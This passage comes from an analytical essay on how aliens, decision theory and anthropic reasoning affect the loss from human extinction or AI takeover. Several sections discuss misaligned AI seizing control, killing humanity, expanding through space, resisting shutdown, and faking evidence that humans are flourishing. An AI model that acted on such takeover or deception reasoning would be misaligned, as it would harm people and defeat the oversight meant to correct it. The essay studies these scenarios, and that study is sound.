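He doesn't explain the 70%. He may have rounded up to allow for variations in the model, but it looks more like a leftover from an earlier run, because his calculations use both 64% and 70%. He writes that preventing extinction would be 36% as valuable as usual if aliens were as good as humans, which is 1 − 0.64. But he also says that if both humans and aliens did more harm than good, human expansion would still be an improvement as long as aliens were over 1.4 times as bad as humans. That threshold is 1/0.7; using 64% would make it 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

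The gap between 64% and 70% is smaller than the effect of changing the model's assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| Planets form earlier and civilizations appear quickly | 49% |
| Probes never regain lost speed | 51% |
| Civilizations are visible from afar and spread at half of light speed | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to appear | 60% |
| None (main simulation) | 64% |
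| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to appear | 73% |
| Planets form later and civilizations appear slowly | 81% |

The results are this stable because many errors cancel. If probes travel faster, aliens can come from farther away to claim what humanity leaves. But the empty sky is then stronger evidence that expanding civilizations are rare, because more of them could have reached us by now. As long as probes can keep regaining speed, the two effects cancel exactly.

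The effect of timing doesn't cancel out, because the empty sky limits how many expanding civilizations could have appeared in the past, while the recovered share depends heavily on how many appear from now on. If most Earth-like planets formed early, few civilizations will appear later to claim humanity's share. If planet formation peaked late, civilizations may be appearing in large numbers about now, too far away for us to see. Finnveden calculated that self-indication gives the late scenario about 7.5 times the weight of the main scenario, before considering the astronomical evidence.

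In a discussion of the results, he said he had little confidence in his exact distribution for f but expected the recovered share to be between 30% and 95%. That range seems about right for anyone who accepts his way of weighting universes.

### Riché's saturation hypothesis

In 2025 Maxime Riché, who studies what alien civilizations imply for long-term priorities, named this idea the "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis". It holds that most of the resources a civilization from Earth would claim will end up with some expanding civilization anyway. He describes the hypothesis as "84% representative of reality", meaning that he estimates other civilizations would claim 84% of those resources, not that the hypothesis has an 84% chance of being true.

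He illustrates the mechanism with a deliberately simple model. All civilizations start at the same moment, expand at the speed of light and are scattered at random, with an average of D of them in each volume the size of the reachable universe. A galaxy that humanity leaves empty is recovered if at least one other civilization can reach it, so

s = 1 − e^(−D)

The recovered share is 1% when D is 0.01, 63% when D is 1 and 95% when D is 3. So aliens would take either almost none of humanity's share or almost all of it, unless the density of civilizations falls within a narrow range.

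The model is too simple for the real estimate because it ignores that civilizations that start late can't reach as far. Riché based that estimate on results from Finnveden's and Cook's simulations instead. The 84% comes from Cook's simulation, and Riché got it by measuring the area under a published curve. His estimate by eye was about 82%. Measuring the area is a reasonable method, but the last digit isn't reliable.

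Timing probably explains most of the gap between 64% and 84%. In Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the formation of stars with habitable planets peaks about 12 billion years after the Big Bang, billions of years later than in Finnveden's. The hard steps in Cook's model also make civilizations appear later. Finnveden's late scenario gives 81%, close to Riché's reading of Cook.

### Why the decision theory changes the answer

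Followers of evidential decision theory take into account the choices of distant civilizations that are correlated with ours, while followers of causal decision theory don't. In a large enough universe, some of those civilizations contain people exactly like us facing exactly our choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that your nearest exact copy is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. You can't affect that copy, but if you decide to work on preventing extinction, you can be practically certain that it decides the same.

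Causal decision theorists think this is irrelevant, because learning what happens somewhere is different from making it happen. The usual reply is that an exact copy can't choose differently from you, so it makes no sense to evaluate your options as if its choice would stay fixed while yours changed. Philosophers still disagree, and the recovered share depends almost entirely on which side is right.

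To see why, imagine two equally likely universes. The sparse one has no aliens, and humanity would get the whole reachable region. In the crowded one, humanity would get 5% of the region, and aliens would claim 90% of that 5% if humanity failed. The crowded universe also has a thousand times as many civilizations like ours.

A causal decision theorist who leaves each universe's probability at 50% compares a stake of 1 in the sparse universe with a stake of 0.05 in the crowded one. Aliens would recover 0.045 of a total of 1.05, or about 4%. For an evidential decision theorist, the choice in the crowded universe happens a thousand times, so the stake there is 50. Aliens would then recover 45 of a total of 51, or about 88%. Both theorists agree on what the two universes are like and how likely each is.

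Riché sets out several such weighting schemes. They differ in whose choices count along with ours, and in whether they also weight each universe by the resources at stake there.

| Whose choices count | Weighted by resources? | Using Finnveden | Using Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ours | No | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| Only ours | Yes | probably under 1% | probably under 50% |
| Exact copies | No | probably just over 64% | 90% |
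| Exact copies | Yes | 64% | 84% |
| Near copies, or everyone who shapes an expanding civilization | Yes | probably over 64% | probably over 84% |

The limits of 1% and 50% are rough. They are the chances, before any weighting for copies, that there are at least three expanding civilizations per reachable universe.

The estimates in the bottom row are higher because exact copies of us must all see an empty sky, which few civilizations do in a very crowded universe. Near copies, as Riché defines them, could live at any time in cosmic history, so crowded universes still contain many of them. His last group is the people who largely determine what their civilization does in space. On Earth, he suggests, these might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand. He thinks there could be enough of them to make up for a very weak correlation between their choices and ours. Nobody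 has measured that correlation, so the exact-copy estimates seem safer.

The low estimates depend on both causal decision theory and something like self-sampling, though Riché associates them with causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist who uses self-indication gives crowded universes extra weight by assigning them a higher probability, and so ends up with the same 64% or 84%. The recovered share is also small for average utilitarians who use anthropic decision theory, because they should mostly act as if Earth's civilization were the only one that could reach this region.

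Riché suggests that evidential decision theory will dominate even for someone unsure which decision theory is correct, because much more is at stake if the copies count, though he admits the argument isn't fully rigorous. In the example of the two universes, someone who gives evidential decision theory a 10% chance of being correct and adds up the stakes in this way gets a recovered share of 75%. If they instead give each theory weight in proportion to its probability, the share is 13%. There is no agreed way to compare stakes between decision theories, so I wouldn't treat either figure as the right one.

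In this example, a causal decision theorist who gives equal weight to self-sampling and self-indication should expect aliens to recover only about 3% of what humanity expects to claim. Self-sampling implies that humanity has the whole region to itself, while self-indication implies that humanity gets 5% of it and that aliens would recover 64% of that 5%. The expected recovery is small, even though this person thinks aliens are as likely as not, because nearly all the galaxies humanity stands to gain are in the scenario without aliens.

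Riché also argues that the recovered share rises if we are less sure how common civilizations are. This is convincing for people who count copies, because a wider distribution gives some probability to universes with several civilizations per reachable region, and counting copies gives those universes more weight. Finnveden's starting distribution gave a 99% chance to fewer than three civilizations per reachable region, and he still got a recovered share of 64%. Extra uncertainty raises the share much less for people who don't count copies. Raising the probability of the crowded universe in the example from 1% to 50% increases their recovered share only from about 0.05% to 4%.

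### Stars that burn out before anyone arrives

Aliens might reach humanity's galaxies long after humanity would have. Riché guesses, from one of Cook's scenarios, that the delay could be as long as 40 billion years, or longer. Stars like the Sun last about 10 billion years, so after a long delay much of the stars' fuel might be gone.

He estimates that this loss averages 6%, which lowers the recovered share from 84% to 79%. He gives a 50% chance that the most important resource is one that hardly decays, such as dark matter, dark energy or loose gas, and a 20% chance that a new civilization from Earth makes the delay short. In the other 30% of cases, he assumes a loss of about 20%, based on stars a little smaller than the Sun that last 100 billion years.

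The lifetime of 100 billion years looks too long, since the Center on Long-Term Risk gives 15 to 30 billion years for these stars. Over an average delay of 20 billion years, a star that lasts 30 billion years would use up two thirds of its fuel. Applying that loss to all the resources in the bad 30% of cases would cut the recovered share to about 67%. That figure is pessimistic because red dwarfs would barely have aged.

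However, a star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as starlight before it burns out, so aliens who could use black holes for energy would find nearly all of the fuel still there. Decay should therefore matter only if even very advanced civilizations have to rely on starlight.

### Another intelligent species on Earth

If humans died out, the next civilization to claim humanity's share might also come from Earth. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, introduce an interview with Christiano by imagining intelligent life evolving again many millions of years after humanity is gone. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon* considers how to store records for such a successor, which might appear in about 100 million years.

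That delay is short on a cosmic scale. At the rate Ord gives, waiting 100 million years would put about 2% of reachable galaxies out of range. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so there might be time for several attempts.

One online commenter estimated the chance that another civilization would evolve on Earth after us from the fact that humans and chimpanzees split only about 5.5 million years ago. If a chimpanzee-like ape takes that long on average to lead to a civilization, the chance that none appears in a billion years is about 1 in 10⁷⁹. The commenter added that the real chance is higher because the model could be wrong. It could be very wrong, because the time this step took, like the time Earth's other hard steps took, is weak evidence of how unlikely it was. If the step from ape to civilization usually takes 100 billion years, the chance of repeating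 it in one billion is only 1%. The chance of a successor also depends on which other species die with us. A pandemic that kills only humans leaves other apes alive, but a disaster that kills all large animals might set evolution back hundreds of millions of years.

If a new species has a 50% chance of evolving and expanding, and loses 2% of the galaxies by starting late, the recovered share rises from 64% to about 82%, or from 84% to about 92%. The share rises most for people who expect no aliens, from zero to 49%. Re-evolution doesn't depend on copies or on self-indication, so it is the only form of recovery that a causal decision theorist who uses self-sampling has to take seriously.

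Christiano (2018), in *Sending a message to the future*, roughly estimated that spending $10 million on leaving carefully chosen messages to help such a successor could make extinction about 1/300 less bad. The estimate excludes extinction caused by AI, because an AI that had taken over Earth would presumably still be here and could easily prevent a rival species from taking its place.

### What is left when humanity's share is small

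High estimates of the recovered share tend to go with low estimates of R. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, argued in 2022 that there would still be a lot to lose. Like Hanson, he infers from humanity's early arrival that aliens are fairly common. But he thinks intelligent life could have appeared on Earth 100 million years sooner if the dinosaurs hadn't prevented it, and that aliens much closer than 100 million light years would probably have reached Earth by now. So even with aliens on all sides, Earth's civilization might control a sphere with a radius of about 250 million light years.

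That is about one part in 290,000 of the volume reachable at light speed. If galaxies are spread evenly, it would still contain some 70,000 of them, with at least 300 times as many stars as the supercluster in Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste.

If humans died out in such a universe and left no successor, aliens would probably fill the whole sphere within a few hundred million years. The recovered share would be close to 100%, and the long-run loss would depend almost entirely on how aliens compare with humans. But Soares was concerned with misaligned AI, and the recovered share doesn't reduce the loss in that case. If the AI expands and can hold its borders, it gets all 70,000 galaxies, however many aliens there are outside them.

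## Would an AI that took over spread through space and keep aliens out?

In Soares's scenario, the AI gets 70,000 galaxies only if it leaves Earth and can hold the ones it reaches. Otherwise aliens can take them, just as they could if an engineered pandemic had wiped out humanity.

In a question on an online forum, someone argued that if aliens would use the space well, people should put more effort into preventing AI disasters, because a rogue AI would probably keep aliens away and a biological disaster wouldn't. A commenter agreed about the classic scenario, in which a single superintelligent AI kills everyone and expands because resources help it achieve its goals, but thought that many other AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens. The commenter also thought that general arguments about what AIs want can't justify more than 90% confidence in any feature of the world after an AI catastrophe.

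### Why an AI might expand

Almost any large aim is easier to achieve with more resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the part of this idea that can be proved. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and Π₂ a larger set that includes all of them. If the old plans still work as well as before, then, whatever the agent wants,

best expected value using Π₂ ≥ best expected value using Π₁

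An AI with a million galaxies could do anything that an AI with one galaxy could do by ignoring the other 999,999, so it would be at least as well off. But it may be only equally well off, in which case it gains nothing from the extra galaxies. The argument also assumes that having the extra options has no downside.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each would carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If expansion takes this little energy, an AI with even a slight interest in distant resources would probably go and get them. The essay concludes that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization.

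An AI with a modest aim might still expand for safety. If it wanted only to preserve one object on Earth, it could never be certain of succeeding, but it could improve its chances with spare copies, shields and early warning of threats. This is a good reason to settle some other star systems, but a weaker reason to settle billions of galaxies, since each extra galaxy adds less protection than the last.

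Expansion into space also requires only one willing AI. If ten AIs share control after a takeover and nine have no interest in space, the tenth can still launch probes that build more probes unless someone stops it.

### Why an AI might not

An AI might be able to destroy humanity before it could survive alone. Riché points out that causing extinction may take only intellectual work, which AI will probably automate before physical work, but an AI needs physical labour to keep running. An AI that could design a lethal virus might still depend on people to mine metals and repair power stations. An AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to wait until robots could do those jobs, so this scenario requires an AI that is reckless, mistaken or indifferent to its own survival.

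Developers might make AIs indifferent on purpose, because they have good reasons to train them to accept shutdown, avoid large side effects and care little about the distant future. But a takeover would be evidence that this training had at least partly failed. Finnveden makes a similar point about the hope that training will make AIs kind. If AIs have disempowered humanity, people evidently didn't have that much control over the AIs' values.

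AIs might also ruin each other. Riché suggests that wars between them could be decided in milliseconds, too fast for the long reasoning that makes them so capable. They could prepare strategies in advance, but their opponents would try to make those strategies useless. If several AIs could each wreck the planet's industry, a war might leave nobody able to launch anything into space.

An impatient AI might expand and still leave nearly everything to aliens. Suppose it values a resource 1% less for each year it has to wait. A star five light years away, reached at half the speed of light, is still worth 90% as much as one it could have today. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so it would be worth less than 1 part in 10 to the power of 10,000 of what it would be worth today. This AI might fill the Milky Way star by star and never cross to another large galaxy.

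The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues more generally that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

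That is mainly a reason to think a takeover is less likely. An AI that has already taken over has shown that it will seize power even when this does enormous harm to others. But it might have seized power only to make sure nobody could switch it off, and have no further use for power once it was safe.

Thorstad's criticism of a well-known theorem applies more directly to expansion. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent tends to do best by keeping its options open. Shutting down leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most assignments favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there. Counting options therefore can't tell us whether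 an AI would settle other galaxies or spend eternity in a simulation. (Even an AI that preferred the simulation might want more computers to run it on.)

An AI might also avoid expanding because it could lose control of whatever it sent out. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Henry Thompson, 2025) cites a 2018 argument by Gans that a paperclip maximizer might not seize all resources because it couldn't control the other AIs it would need to do so. The problem would be worst in space, where a correction could take millions of years to reach a probe in another galaxy. But an AI could send exact copies of itself, each carrying a stored original to check later versions against. Forethought describes the same technique as a way to keep an AI-run institution loyal to its constitution indefinitely.

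Thompson's own model suggests that the AIs most dangerous to people might be the least interested in distant galaxies. In the model, a patient AI with total power over humans takes only part of what they produce, because taking everything would leave less to take later. The worst outcome for humans requires an AI that they can neither punish nor escape, and that cares little about the future. If so, the AIs that cause human extinction would tend not to be the ones that expand through space. But the model assumes the AI wants what humans produce, and a superintelligence with plenty of robots might not.

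### How likely is expansion?

Riché assumes a 50% chance that misaligned AI would lead to an expanding civilization. He doesn't derive this figure, which applies to AIs that destroy humanity and then fail as well as those that take over and last.

A takeover by definition gives the AI lasting control, which rules out AIs that can't survive without people. The chance that such an AI expands between galaxies seems to be about 80%. Launching probes would take almost none of its resources, and there would be plenty of time for some part of an AI civilization to decide to do it. A much higher estimate would require knowing more about its goals than anyone does. Across all disasters in which AI kills everyone, including those the AI doesn't survive, the chance of expansion seems closer to 60%. Both figures are judgments that nobody has a good way to test.

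People who accept the self-indication assumption should give a slightly lower estimate of the chance that a takeover AI would expand. By Olson and Ord's reasoning, they should favour theories on which few civilizations like ours expand, counting expansion by an AI that took over. Suppose half of all such civilizations lose control to AI, and 90% of the rest expand. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that 90% or 30% of takeover AIs expand would end up 60% confident in the 30% figure. Their estimate of the chance that a takeover AI would expand would fall from 60% to 54%.

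### Can the first to arrive keep a galaxy?

In Finnveden's simulation, whoever reaches a point in space first keeps it permanently. This is realistic only if defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering one.

In 2026 Wiblin presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilizations in neighbouring galaxies. Each uses all the stars in its galaxy and has invented everything useful, and neither can break the known laws of physics. The attacker has three main weapons.

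The most frightening weapon is a laser powered by a whole galaxy. At 10³⁵ watts, it could blow Earth apart in about a millisecond, with no warning, because nothing travels faster than its light. But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could hit a planet on a predictable orbit but would almost always miss small habitats that changed course at random.

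The laser would also be very hard to focus. Infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would spread to a spot about 60 million kilometres across at Andromeda. To concentrate the light on something the size of Earth, the attacker would need a mirror, or a synchronized array of mirrors, several million kilometres wide. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) finds more generally that black holes could supply enormous amounts of energy, but most weapons fail to deliver it to the target in a concentrated enough form.

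The attacker could instead fire solid projectiles that steer themselves towards their targets. At 90% of light speed, one launched from Andromeda would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, so the defender might have a long time to prepare. Accelerating a one-tonne projectile to that speed takes about 10²⁰ joules, but the defender only has to push it off course. A sideways push of 25 metres per second, a little over an hour before impact, would make it miss by 100 kilometres and give it less than a million joules of sideways kinetic energy. Even if only a millionth of the energy used by the defender's laser went into that motion, the defender would use about a hundred million times less energy than the attacker. The defender therefore starts with a huge advantage, although the projectile could try to correct its course and thousands might arrive together.

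An invasion fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, probably in full view, and then fight an enemy that could draw on the industry of a whole galaxy. Wiblin concludes that even a paperclip maximizer would end up with more paperclips by using and defending its own galaxy than by invading its neighbours.

Assuming that both sides are equally advanced may make the defender look somewhat safer than it is. A few newly arrived probes could not defend a galaxy against a civilization that had spent a billion years preparing. But they wouldn't stay weak for long, because probes moving at 80% of light speed could cross the Milky Way in about 125,000 years, while help or enemies from the next large galaxy would take millions of years to arrive. The AI would be most vulnerable while confined to Earth, but Wiblin thinks an alien attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, since none has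 come in the past billion years.

### Borders, trade and war

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) works out where the border would fall between two civilizations that neither fight nor share. If they start at the same time and expand at the same speed, the border is a plane halfway between them. If one starts later, the border is a hyperboloid that curves around it, because every point on the border is closer to the later civilization by the same distance.

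An AI would therefore get about the same territory as a human-guided civilization that expanded at the same speed. If humans spent a million years deciding what to do before setting out, and aliens were spreading towards them at 80% of light speed, humans would lose only about 400,000 light years at the border. In Soares's sphere, which has a radius of 250 million light years, that is about 0.5% of the volume.

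Civilizations that could gain little by fighting might still want to bargain. Wiblin suggests that a civilization that objected to its neighbour's behaviour could probably change it with fewer resources through trade or negotiation than through war. An AI that kept aliens out of its galaxies might still agree to use some of those galaxies in ways the aliens liked. But *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on interstellar deterrence, argues that a civilization could hardly verify another's promises without visiting it. The paper also assumes that no defence works every time.

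If attackers have the advantage, arriving first matters much less. Aliens might take back the galaxies an AI had claimed, which would make a takeover more like an extinction that left no successor. Or the AI might conquer aliens that a human-guided civilization would have left alone, so the loss from the takeover would exceed humanity's share of the galaxies. Either side might also destroy resources that it couldn't capture. An AI determined to leave its enemies with nothing might want a weapon that made stars explode, though the weapon would be useless to a paperclip maximizer seeking metal.

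Attackers probably have an advantage at short range. A satellite near Earth follows a predictable path, and a small piece of debris can wreck it. Rival AIs would have much less warning of an attack in the same solar system than in different galaxies, so the fight over who gets to leave Earth could be far more dangerous than anything afterwards. Between galaxies, the distances make defence much easier, and Finnveden's rule seems about right.

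### How the possibility of aliens might change an AI's behaviour

A recent online essay argues that even a misaligned AI might spare humanity because it could one day meet aliens. Some of them might be powerful AIs that still served their creators, and they might punish an AI that had killed its own creators, or refuse to deal with it. Keeping humans alive would take very little of a galaxy's resources, so it could be worth doing even if such a meeting were unlikely.

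How much this matters depends on the AI's decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory has a reason to spare humans only if it expects their survival to affect what happens to it. An AI that also considers that similar AIs' choices are linked to its own might spare humans because it wants those AIs to show restraint too. But an AI that treats its choices as evidence could also decide against sparing humans, because it sees its own ruthlessness as a sign that it is the sort of AI that wins.

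The essay acknowledges that aliens might not be able to tell whether humans were really flourishing. The AI could fake evidence of this, and aliens who expected it to do so would ignore the evidence. Aliens might also care little about humans, just as diplomats care little about another country's bees.

Even if the argument works, it gives the AI a reason to leave people a planet or a few stars, but little reason to leave aliens any galaxies. If whoever arrives first can keep what they take, an AI that expects rivals should send out probes as soon as it can.

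## How much value would a civilization run by misaligned AI have?

An AI that can defend galaxies against any rival also decides how to use them. If it expands as widely as humanity would have, the value lost in a takeover depends on v(AI), the value the AI creates per unit of resources. In the familiar argument, v(AI) is zero, on a scale where a human-guided future creates 1 per unit.

The value could be higher because the AIs, or other minds they create for their own purposes, have lives worth living, or because the AI wants something worth having and uses its resources to get it. Christiano's 2018 essay on good successors distinguishes these possibilities. An AI capable of joy could want only to cover planets with machinery that feels nothing, while an AI that feels nothing could want to fill the galaxies with happy creatures. Christiano thinks the AI's aims matter far more in the long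 run than its own experiences, because its aims determine how nearly all the matter is used.

### The paperclip maximizer as a forecast

The paperclip maximizer thought experiment illustrates how an AI could be superb at planning and still pursue a goal no human cares about. But treating it as a forecast also means assuming that a misaligned AI would have a single simple goal and that nobody in its civilization would feel anything.

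Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) blames this picture for much of the pessimism about AI-run futures, though its only evidence for this is a poll of Barnett's Twitter followers. Barnett points out that paperclip maximizers could be conscious and enjoy making paperclips. Getting a luxury watch can make a person happy, even though wanting one isn't obviously nobler than wanting a paperclip. He also doubts that real AIs would have goals this strange, since developers train them largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what is valuable. He admits that an AI could learn those ideas without caring about them.

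Christiano imagines an automated PepsiCo doing its "weird-AI-analog of maximizing profit". He finds this just as realistic as the optimists' picture of AIs as humanity's children, spreading through space and making strange art of their own. A corporation seems a better stereotype of misaligned AI than the paperclip maximizer. It is complicated, made by humans and run on human concepts, but a universe full of its activity wouldn't necessarily be any good.

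Averting AI takeover would matter a great deal even if such a future had considerable value. A commenter told Christiano that being replaced by a paperclip maximizer was not so bad, since humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. Christiano replied that if paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding them would still be nearly as important as avoiding extinction. If v(AI) is 0.5, takeover still loses half the value of several hundred million galaxies.

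### Would an AI civilization contain conscious minds?

Barnett argues that misaligned AIs are about as likely to be conscious as aligned ones. Both would probably start with similar training on similar data, and it's hard to see why an AI would need to share human preferences to have experiences.

Barnett also argues that consciousness is probably not rare. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and human and octopus brains share almost no structures. If octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, then consciousness evolved more than once. Barnett thinks AIs that learn to act in a complicated physical world might face the same pressures that produced consciousness in animals.

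The octopus is better evidence about animals than about software, because humans and octopuses share three features, any of which might matter. Both have neurons, both have a body to keep alive, and both evolved by natural selection.

Barnett's appeal to theories of consciousness is stronger. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems at once, so that it can guide speech, memory and planning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model replaces the single broadcast with many parallel processes that keep revising their interpretations of events. Software could do either of these things. Integrated information theory is a prominent exception, because it makes consciousness depend on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On that theory, an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness,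 even if it runs a perfect simulation of a human brain.

Current models' reports about their feelings can't settle whether AIs have experiences, because the models learned to describe feelings from human writing. A model with no experiences would have learned much the same phrases.

Most of the minds in a human-guided future would probably run on computers, as an AI civilization's would. If software can't be conscious, there is far less to gain from a human-guided future too, about a million billion times less by Bostrom's figures for simulated and biological lives. A total utilitarian who isn't sure whether software can be conscious should therefore act mainly on the assumption that it can, and in that case the AI's civilization might also be full of conscious minds. So a 70% chance that AIs are conscious, say, doesn't imply that v(AI) must be at least 30% lower, as people sometimes conclude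 by comparing that chance with the certainty that humans are conscious.

One important exception arises if only certain kinds of hardware can support experience, as integrated information theory suggests. People who wanted happy minds could then find out which kinds do and build those. An AI that didn't care about experience would use whatever hardware took the fewest resources, and its civilization might contain no experiences.

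### Why a powerful AI might not need experience

Consciousness may have evolved to solve problems that engineers can solve without it. For example, a chess program can beat every human player, but few people think it is conscious.

One commenter on Barnett's essay explained why the example of octopuses doesn't persuade some people who expect disaster from AI. They see intelligence as the ability to find actions that achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. On this view, joy, curiosity and friendship are among the things humans use that ability to pursue, not parts of the ability itself. Even if consciousness evolved many times, a machine that only has to find good plans might not need it. The commenter thought this view of intelligence was probably wrong, and it does fit a chess program better than it fits a model trained on human conversation.

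But the AIs that take over may be very different from the ones that later fill the galaxies. They would have billions of years to redesign themselves and the machines that work for them. If experience takes any extra computation, an AI that doesn't value it has a reason to remove it. If flexible thought requires experience, experience would survive, but perhaps only in a few systems, because most of a galaxy's computers might be doing repetitive work that doesn't need flexible thought.

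Barnett's evidence about evolution and training mostly concerns the AIs that take over, but nearly all the resources would be used later. So an AI civilization seems fairly likely to contain some conscious minds, but those minds seem much less likely to use a large share of its resources.

Those minds might also be miserable. Pain is widespread among animals, probably because it controls behaviour effectively. An AI that was indifferent to suffering would build workers that felt pain if they did the job better, and it wouldn't have the sympathy that sometimes restrains humans. But pain is a crude motivator. A worker that can foresee damage may not need pain to avoid it, and even very determined people don't usually hurt themselves to stay motivated. Fear and stress might be more useful to intelligent workers than pain. Nobody knows whether experiences that arose as a by-product of an AI's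 work would be good or bad on balance, so an average value close to zero seems reasonable, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

### Which AIs would be good successors?

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This standard is demanding because, if extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future run by a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

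Accounting for aliens slightly raises the value a good successor would need to have. If aliens recovered Finnveden's figure of 64% of humanity's share and used it 60% as well as humans, extinction would be worth about 0.38, and a good successor would have to be worth at least 0.94.

When Christiano forced himself to guess, he estimated that what typical misaligned AIs did for their own reasons would recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align them. That amounts to a v(AI) of 0.25 if the AI expands as widely as humans would. He said more thought might move his estimate to zero or above 90%.

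He also thought sympathy was a bad guide to which AIs would make good successors. Companies will soon be able to build AIs that are extremely good at seeming sympathetic, so people may be misled if they feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. The result might be something like his example of an automated PepsiCo that seems more human than humans do, where anyone who objected to giving it the universe would look like a monster. If an AI can suffer, we could owe it decent treatment without owing it the galaxies, just as we can owe decent treatment to a person we would never make dictator.

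### Civilizations that hand control to one another

Christiano nevertheless argues that some misaligned AIs would be good successors. He starts with the golden rule, arguing that most people would be uneasy if humans ruined another intelligent species' prospects just because humans got there first. He thinks that if aligning AI is very difficult, a good cosmic citizen might prefer handing control to an alien mind over risking extinction.

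He then describes a scheme that he admits is wildly impractical. Instead of training an AI, people simulate the evolution of life on an Earth-like planet until a civilization appears. Just before it reaches our level of maturity, they show it the real world and give it control. The simulated people would run perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, and ecological disasters couldn't kill them, so they could probably handle the dangers of AI better than we can.

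If every civilization did this, each would lose its own world and get another through some other civilization's simulation, without anyone having to take the 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilization could keep its own world and still accept another civilization's. So Christiano suggests testing each simulated civilization and giving control only to one that would have given up control to another civilization rather than risk extinction.

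Suppose that of 100 civilizations, 50 are willing to hand over control and 50 are selfish. The selfish ones never hand over control and always take the gamble, so on average they lose five of their 50 worlds.

| What the willing civilizations do | Worlds they end up with | Worlds the selfish ones end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble too | 45 | 45 |
| Hand over without testing | 25 | 70 |
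| Hand over only to other willing civilizations | 50 | 45 |

With testing, willing civilizations do better than they would by gambling, and selfish ones don't benefit at their expense. A civilization that would hand its world to anyone should fail the test, because giving it control is little better than picking a civilization at random. If only one civilization in ten passes, finding one takes about ten simulations.

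A follower of evidential decision theory might accept the scheme because our willingness to hand over control is evidence that similar civilizations are willing too. Christiano thinks that even people who count only what their acts cause should find it attractive, because we might be the simulated civilization and would then have to pass the test to get out.

The test would be hard to run. The simulated people would have to decide what to do about AI, and by then AI might be doing much of their thinking. In that case, their simulators couldn't learn the answer without running that AI too. One commenter thought predicting what aliens would do might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more optimistic, because people who could rerun evolution could watch the aliens in thousands of other situations first. It also isn't clear how to define the test, since whether one civilization passes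 depends on whether the civilizations it would choose would pass.

If the argument works, an AI can be a good successor without sharing its makers' goals. But this gives little reason to expect a takeover to go well. The argument supports giving control to minds that came from roughly the same process as we did and would have given up their own world to avoid a disaster. Today's AIs come from a very different process, and one that had seized control from its makers would be unlikely to pass the test.

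Christiano would still much prefer an aligned AI, because people could then take their time and hand over control later if that turned out to be right. Barnett objected to a similar appeal to keeping options open, arguing that delaying AI preserves options only if the humans who will choose have especially good values.

### Barnett's case that few humans are utilitarians

Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, predicted that people who learn how to align AI will use it mostly to increase their own consumption. He cited figures showing that only about 3.1% of American household spending in 2019 went to gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, yet they still spend nearly all their money on themselves, their families and their friends. Aligned AI would make them richer again, but Barnett saw little reason to think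 it would make them selfless.

His 2024 essay applies this to total utilitarianism. Few people are total utilitarians, and the desire for children is becoming less common. People deliberately create other conscious creatures mainly to use them, as when farmers breed animals for meat. Most people would also rather protect wild places than cover them with computers full of happy minds. A misaligned AI without that preference might use the same land in a way that a total utilitarian would like better.

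If humans and AIs would both mostly ignore total utilitarianism, replacing humans with AIs needn't lose much value by utilitarian standards. AIs that had learned human moral concepts might even be more utilitarian than people. Barnett concluded that work on aligning AI might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though he thought it was clearly good for people alive today.

But Barnett explained in the comments that by "unaligned" he meant any AI that doesn't share the preferences of its makers or users, in the way that employees don't share all of their employer's. He didn't mean an AI that has taken over. Companies would still train such AIs to be helpful and to behave in human ways. In *Matthew Barnett's shortform*, he says he would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control over the future, much as people give some to their children.

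That attitude could be reasonable toward an AI that keeps promises and obeys laws. It is much less reasonable toward one that has permanently taken control from everyone else, because the takeover would be a sign that training hadn't made the AI kind. Most of Barnett's reasons for expecting AIs to have human-like values are also reasons to expect that they wouldn't take over.

### Value on purpose and value by accident

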